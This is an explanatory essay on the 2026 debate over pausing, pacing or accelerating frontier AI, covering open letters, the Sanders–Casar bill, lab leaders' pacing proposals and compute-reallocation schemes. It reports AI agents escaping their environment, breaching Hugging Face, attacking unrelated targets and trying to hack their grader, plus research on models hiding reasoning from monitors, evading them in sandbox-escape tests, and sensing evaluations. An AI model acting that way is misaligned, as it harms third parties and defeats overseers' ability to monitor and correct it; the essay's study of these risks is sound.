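# Whether to pause or speed up AI development, and what audience polls on the question can show

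## What pausing, pacing and accelerating mean, and how the question arose

Artificial intelligence companies release more capable systems every few months, and since 2023 their own staff, outside researchers and politicians have argued over whether that work should stop, slow down or go faster. The argument is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. It mostly does not concern the AI in spam filters, route planners and medical scanners. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, do most of the frontier work in the United States. People in the field call these companies labs. Their main foreign rivals are Chinese companies.

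### The basic terms

To train a model, a company uses thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model until its answers improve. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. The computing power used for both is called compute. The distinction between training and inference matters because most proposals for a pause would restrict training but not inference, which is what customers pay for.

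Compute also gives regulators something to measure. Before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, but the company knows roughly how much computation the training will use. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called the computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. However, training methods get more efficient, so the same amount of compute produces a stronger model later than it does now.

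Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned system may competently pursue something else. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the next round of research faster. It was still mostly a thought experiment in 2023. By early September 2026, OpenAI had announced that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

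Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary, and a law's reach would depend on the exact wording. Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, set a lower bar in their 2026 bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their definition includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model could meet that definition years before it could outperform all humans.

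### The range of options

Six positions cover most of what people have seriously proposed. They run from the strictest limit to an active push for speed.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to build or run such a system. Companies could still sell their current models and build narrow ones, for instance to design drugs or manage power grids. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill he proposed with Sanders would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". Drafters of such a ban have to decide how early in development it should apply, because no one can test a model for superintelligence until it has been trained. To address this, their bill would also ban systems that show certain warning signs, such as an ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions.

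An indefinite pause on the largest training runs would bar companies from starting any run above a threshold of compute or capability. It would not require a definition of superintelligence. The pause would have no set end date, though it might be designed to end once a condition was met, such as a regulator being ready to review new models. Companies could keep working on smaller models and developing new uses for models they had already trained.

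A pause of fixed length would stop the same runs and let the same things continue, but it would end on a known date, whatever had happened in the meantime. The best-known proposal was for six months. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, proposes a simple way to enforce a temporary halt by requiring companies to spend all of their compute on inference for outside customers. The companies would keep earning revenue but would have no compute left for training. The forecasters acknowledge that a company could still stockpile training data for use after the pause, and that its engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

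Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project would use much the same method as for a pause, but less strictly. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, to limit recursive self-improvement, the government could let companies use AI for AI research only if that AI had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The forecasters prefer a system that limits risk directly, though they think it would take the longest to prepare. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set limit. In each case new models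 would still appear, though usually later than they otherwise would.

Without new limits, governments would leave the pace to companies and existing laws. A company could still stop voluntarily. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI made similar conditional promises in 2025. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders reminded the companies of these promises in an August 2026 letter. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work that month after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

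Governments could go further and actively speed up AI development by paying for research, approving data centers and power plants more quickly, or removing rules that hold companies back. People use "acceleration" both for this kind of help and for governments simply staying out of the way, so the term is nearly as loose as "pause".

### What people have meant by a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary that sorts the contributions into five groups.

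- A simple pause asks companies to stop for six months, or somewhat longer, and then lets them carry on.
- A surgical pause comes just before AI turns dangerous, and lasts no longer than the careful developers' lead over their rivals.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency that can vet new models, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.
- A total stop rules out frontier development even under a regulator, on the view that a dangerous model might fool its examiners.
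- No pause means continuing at the current rate.

The organisers could not find anyone to argue for the simple pause, even though many of the participants had signed an open letter asking for one. They had signed it to support various stronger positions. David Manheim, who wrote in favour of the regulatory version, concluded afterwards that the terms had misled people and that many opponents were against something supporters had not proposed.

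People agreed somewhat more on what a serious pause would involve. Governments would ban models above a certain size, for example any trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They would track high-performance chips domestically and refuse to export them to countries that had not agreed to the pause. Smaller models would remain legal, perhaps with some oversight.

The word "pause" has since taken on other meanings. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers pause when a safety test finds that a model has dangerous capabilities, so there may be many pauses or none. In March 2026 Sanders proposed pausing the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress had passed AI legislation, as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* describes. Under a moratorium on construction alone, a company could still train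 any model its existing data centers could handle. Someone who says yes to "a pause" could have any of these meanings in mind.

### From the first open letter to September 2026

The public dispute began on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to include every important developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter specified that "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and products already on the market could stay there. It has 31,810 signatures, but no laboratory complied. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the oversight it had in mind would take longer than six months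 to build, but hoped that the pause would at least bring the companies together and push politicians to act.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Work on less capable systems could continue. The prohibition had no end date and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Within weeks the institute had counted almost 65,000 signatures, and the total later passed 134,000.

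Even the signatories interpret their one-sentence statement differently. A scientist who had signed it wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban and "not a call for a temporary pause". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another signatory, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text permits both readings, since its conditions set a safety standard if they can be met but amount to a ban if nobody ever meets them.

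In 2026 people inside the AI companies took up the argument. At Davos in January, the heads of leading laboratories said that slowing down would probably be better for everyone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

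On September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, Sanders and Casar announced their plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The next day, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to pace development together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

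Then, on Saturday, September 12, the heads of leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. An hour later, Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

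None of them had proposed to stop. Altman said in the days that followed that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Others in the industry did not join them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that each laboratory should set its own safe pace, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. The four who agreed had not settled how much to slow down or who would check that they had.

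### The US government's response

Before September, federal policy had leaned towards leaving the companies alone. In May 2026 President Trump pulled out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had considered certain, Fortune (2026) reported, although more than 60 of his supporters had just urged him to have the government test powerful models before release. Four days before the laboratory heads spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because China would not.

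The events of September 12 did not change that position. At the United Nations on September 22, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill the next day. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

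China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington that same week. Roll Call reported that Sanders pressed Trump to seek joint limits on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence, and that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Trump had described AI as a race in his speech at the United Nations, saying that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way.

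## The case for a pause or a ban

People who want frontier development stopped disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how long a halt should last and what it should cover. They do share an argument, which in its strongest form has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities of AI systems are advancing faster than anyone's ability to control them.
2. Losing control of a sufficiently capable system could be irreversible.
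3. Nobody can show that the next system will be safe.
4. Therefore the burden of proof lies on those who want to build it, and until they have met that burden they should not proceed.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can accept the conclusion as readily as someone who puts it at 95%, provided the loss would be large enough and permanent.

### Capability and control

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 systems, describes an "extraordinary pace of development". Testing has not kept up. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said in July that they were getting far less time to study each model, while compute costs rose sharply and the models' abilities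 became harder to measure.

The Hugging Face breach that same month became the main example for supporters of a pause. OpenAI's models carried it out on their own during safety testing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the breach involved more than 1,000 AI agents and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

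Meta and Anthropic also reported incidents in which models went rogue, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). When UK AISI tested hacking ability, its agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August and discussed it again in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

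Developers can tolerate some misbehaviour from an AI system if they reliably catch it. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In practice, a developer often has one AI model monitor another model's actions, chain of thought, or both. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, and it can reveal an intention to misbehave before any harm is done. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity but acknowledges that the method, like every other known method, lets some misbehaviour through.

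That opportunity is shrinking. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. AISI then tracked those foundations in its tests of unreleased models. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

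UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Models are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when a tester asks them to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

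OpenAI reached a similar conclusion three weeks earlier, although it has a commercial interest in finding the opposite. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how different stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought and to control what its chain of thought contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Later training by trial and reward could make models better at controlling what they wrote, as could training on text from other models. Companies use these same methods to make models more capable, so the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

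OpenAI reasonably calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can conceal its reasoning may have no tendency to do so, and AISI's sandbox test measured what models could do when instructed. The results therefore give little indication of how often a model would deceive its developer unprompted. But they do make a clean report from a monitor weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, which is enough to support the first premise.

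### Why a failure could be irreversible

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and engineers design later bridges to avoid the same fault. AI companies have been able to work this way so far, since OpenAI eventually discovered the Hugging Face breach and could study it. But this method doesn't work if a failure leaves nobody able to learn from it.

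Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think that superintelligence would bring that kind of failure. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, every human being will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They understand this process far better than its result. A model that scores well in training may not have acquired the goals its trainers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception.

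A superintelligence with almost any goal of its own would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Humans would be in its way even if it didn't hate them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win for the same reason that a strong chess program beats an amateur, a result that is easy to predict even though nobody can predict the program's moves.

The failure would be irreversible because engineers would get only one real attempt. They can test their safety methods on models too weak to overpower humanity, but success there does not guarantee that the methods will work on the first model strong enough to do so.

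Two steps in this argument are especially open to dispute. Today's models learn from human writing and human corrections, so they may absorb their trainers' aims far more faithfully than humans absorbed evolution's. Capabilities may also grow in small increments, so that engineers can learn from each model roughly how the next will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that even on a gradual path, some model will be the first that is able to take control, and people pass that point only once. This is a good answer to anyone counting on a second try, but their near-certainty depends on the first try failing, which it does not establish.

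People inside the AI companies differ in how they judge the risk. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, said in September that the risk from present models is low, but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, gave no odds and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". These are the judgments of people who chose to speak out, and nobody has a tested method for estimating such probabilities. The premise requires only that irreversible failure is a serious possibility,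 so it can hold even if these estimates are inaccurate.

Some irreversible harms would not require superintelligence. Roll Call reported that Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. In his August letter to the companies, he pointed out that researchers had already used AI to develop new viruses. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people, even though humanity would probably survive it.

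### The burden of proof

The third premise, that nobody can show the next system to be safe, is the least controversial of the three. UK AISI states that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". Companies rely instead on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or release. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its own safety cases, but expects monitorability to decline.

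Testing before release is not enough if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. AISI ran an alignment evaluation on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Under American law a company does not need permission to start a large training run, so in effect anyone who wants to prevent the run has to show that it is dangerous. Supporters of a pause want the company to have to show that it is safe. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is an exaggeration, since businesses sell many new products without approval. But governments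 generally do require builders to demonstrate safety first when a failure could kill many people at once, as with airliners and nuclear reactors.

Two researchers defend this reversal by arguing that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. They are David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risk, and Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers. If governments stop too much, people wait longer for the benefits of AI, but a later government can lift the restrictions. Stopping too little may leave no later government to correct the mistake. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, made a similar argument in September, saying that even a 5% chance of a disaster such as the release of a bioweapon was too great a risk.

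Hubinger's estimate illustrates how much this asymmetry matters. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year. With some eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 80 million lives for each year of development, more than the number who now die annually from all causes. If a one-year pause permanently removed a year's worth of that risk, it would be worth an enormous economic cost. But if the risk were the same when training resumed, the pause would only have postponed it. The argument therefore depends on people using the time to make the next system safer.

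Opponents also dispute that a pause is the reversible choice. They fear that it would never end, and point out that the deaths of patients waiting for an AI-designed drug are irreversible. These are serious harms, but they are hard to compare with extinction unless extinction is very unlikely. Anyone who rejects the argument from asymmetry will probably have to argue that extinction is that unlikely.

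A more practical difficulty is deciding what would count as proof of safety. For a new medicine, regulators and companies agree in advance on what a trial must measure. There is no accepted equivalent for a general-purpose AI model, so a demand for proof could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for. Supporters can reply that not knowing how to test a system's safety is hardly a reason to build it. But they still need to explain how companies could ever get permission, and their proposals differ considerably on this.

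### What they would stop

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban because they think it makes no difference which country builds a superintelligence. No domestic licence would satisfy them while present methods are still used.

In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), Krueger calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development, enforced through control of the chips. He thinks a moratorium on data centers would not be enough. He also thinks the politics are changing quickly, and that by the time the new Congress meets in 2027, the debate may be about how to pause rather than whether to. He quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day.

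Grace has long objected to the assumption that slowing down is impossible. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, his notes on her essay, Matuschak records her complaint that AI researchers are ambitious enough to attempt to build something like a god, but give up without trying when someone suggests building it more slowly.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, used to favour narrow technical rules but now supports a pause. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, he said that AI companies had blocked such rules for years and that "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. He has some grounds for the complaint, since an arm of his organisation co-sponsored a California safety bill that several large AI companies opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. But three states now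 have AI safety laws, so narrower rules have not failed everywhere. His argument is strongest as a judgment about Congress, where he believes the midterm elections gave politicians room to discuss a pause openly.

He proposes an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. It would exempt narrow models, such as speech generators and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure. Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing such a pause would require a surveillance state.

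Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It also counts any system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, however it performs on other tasks. An earlier version also included systems that only matched human performance.

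The bill would also ban models that show warning signs it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include deception, self-modification and, according to Roll Call, the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This may be the hardest part of the bill to apply. AI agents have reportedly deceived users already, so the ban could cover models now on sale if regulators read the list literally.

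The bill's temporary pause would begin at once and apply to any system whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations. GPT-4 took about twice that, by outside estimates. The bill would therefore stop developers from training models that are small by today's standards, as well as the few most advanced ones.

Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would oversee its destruction.

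Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls, but the domestic pause would not wait for other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to that.

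Scholz and Cerón Uribe endorsed the bill. In a September poll, 68% of likely voters supported its main provisions. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal to end the competition.

### Whether today's failures point to catastrophe

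The main objection to the premises is that the failures of 2026 were ordinary engineering faults, which engineers can fix. AISI's incident fits this description well. The institute had given its agents internet access to give them the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents misused it. AISI then suspended its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests. By October 1 it had resumed most of its evaluations.

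That sequence doesn't require a machine with ambitions of its own. For it to lead to human extinction, future models would have to develop lasting goals that conflict with ours, hide those goals from increasingly careful developers, and gain the means to overpower everyone. The incidents did not demonstrate all of that. On this view, they are more like early aircraft crashes, which were terrible for those involved but helped engineers learn to build safer planes.

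Supporters of a pause can accept most of this account and still not be reassured by it. AISI made its repairs after the agents had acted against real people. Learning this way is reasonable while the harm is limited, but it will not work for a system whose first serious failure cannot be undone.

Most of the repairs also changed only the agents' surroundings. Restricting internet access limits what an agent can reach without changing what it will attempt, and stronger models will be better at finding gaps in the restrictions. AISI's own December results also show that monitoring is becoming less dependable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a government institute that specialises in testing dangerous models all had incidents within a few months, so it is hard to blame one careless team.

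This reply does not show that the agents at Hugging Face were an early form of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The same incidents could have happened even if alignment turns out to be a routine problem that engineers solve within a few years. Nobody yet knows whether it will, and supporters of a pause consider that uncertainty reason enough to stop. Someone with more faith in engineering could accept the same evidence and conclude that developers should continue in smaller steps, with better containment and more time to study each model before training the next.

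## The case for slowing down without stopping

The laboratory heads who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 believe that developers can learn to build powerful AI safely by building it in steps, as long as safety work keeps up with each step. They worry that the steps have started to come too quickly.

### What the employees asked for

The July letter from employees of frontier companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories want the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people control how fast automated AI development goes. They named no date, compute threshold or amount by which progress should slow. Someone could sign it and still hope nobody ever has to use the tools.

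The case for slowing down starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might then want more time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said people have to build those means before they need them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

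Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Their signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

The letter did not specify the tools. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy, complained that "no one knows what that means". He prefers pacing to a pause. He thinks that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas a government that paces AI can speed up or slow down depending on how well its institutions are coping. But while "pacing" stays vague, as with "pause", opponents can attack things nobody proposed, and supporters can promise benefits that no real mechanism would deliver. Leicht expects governments to try pacing before long and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

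*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds a way of checking compliance to the AI Futures Project's earlier idea of limiting the compute spent on making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide up their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company reduces the share of its compute spent on improving capabilities from 64% to about 19%, and increases the share spent on serving customers from 19% to about 51%.

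Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to put more durable rules in place. The disclosures would not slow AI development by themselves, but they are the kind of tool the employees asked for, because a government could use them to tighten or loosen the cap as the risks became clearer.

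### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that AI development should slow down.

One was speed. Amodei believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors. He sees this happening across the industry, including at Anthropic. He is well placed to know, although a company that sells AI also benefits when people believe its models are improving quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the day before Amodei's second essay came out in November, Google DeepMind also credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

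The other was the Hugging Face breach, where the agents' behaviour troubled Amodei. They attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The agents' behaviour is documented, but the timetable is one informed person's guess.

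Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build powerful AI safely.

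The case depends mostly on the belief that superintelligence can be built safely. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, beating authoritarian states to superintelligence would save nobody, and no one would be left to enjoy the benefits. Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that good choices can make it very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The two camps disagree about whether the same will hold for systems much more capable than people.

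### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside "embedded evaluators" the kind of ongoing access that an employee has. The team could come from METR, for example, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's own staff.

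The main use of evaluators is to let rivals and governments verify a company's promise to slow down, since companies have little reason to take a competitor's word for it. Evaluators could also catch problems that a test of the finished product would miss. In the Hugging Face case, an examination just before release would have come too late. But evaluators would not slow development directly. They can report a dangerous training run but can't stop it, and a company that has let them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

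Anthropic committed to this step in September and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wants governments to require the same of its competitors.

The next step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. In November Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents, but he wanted to keep the export controls on chips.

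The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a common American standard. Trump and six companies signed it on September 29, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. The signatories promised four layers of oversight for frontier models, including internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny. Amodei says the Accord also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

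The Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), writing for Axios in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the Accord leaves room for later federal legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Until that happens, a company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment but no penalty under the Accord.

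Meta and Nvidia could join even though their chief executives had resisted a joint slowdown or new laws earlier that month. The promises concern how carefully a company checks its models, so a company can keep them all while training as fast as before.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines a federal law that would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Anthropic had previously pressed for such assessments of models on sale, so the law would apply the requirement earlier, before the public has seen the model. Government agencies or other outsiders would do testing and auditing. The law would also require embedded evaluators and provide for pacing frontier development as a whole. In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological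 weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The most novel element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

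Such a rule would matter if AI became so good at research that each new model could produce its successor in a week. With no waiting period, a company could then go through 52 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would stretch each cycle to three weeks and allow about 17 generations. A 60-day wait would allow five, and a 90-day wait fewer than four.

A short waiting period protects against a sudden runaway but barely slows development at its ordinary speed. If a company trained a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of that time, and its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

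Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Amodei argues that even this wait is enough to "prevent the tightest version" of the loop, and that it gives human researchers more time to study a model before it helps build the next one (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). He calls the period an experiment and says it may get longer. For now, Anthropic itself decides which of its models advance the frontier and so have to wait, which is one reason the speed limit would work better with outside evaluators on site.

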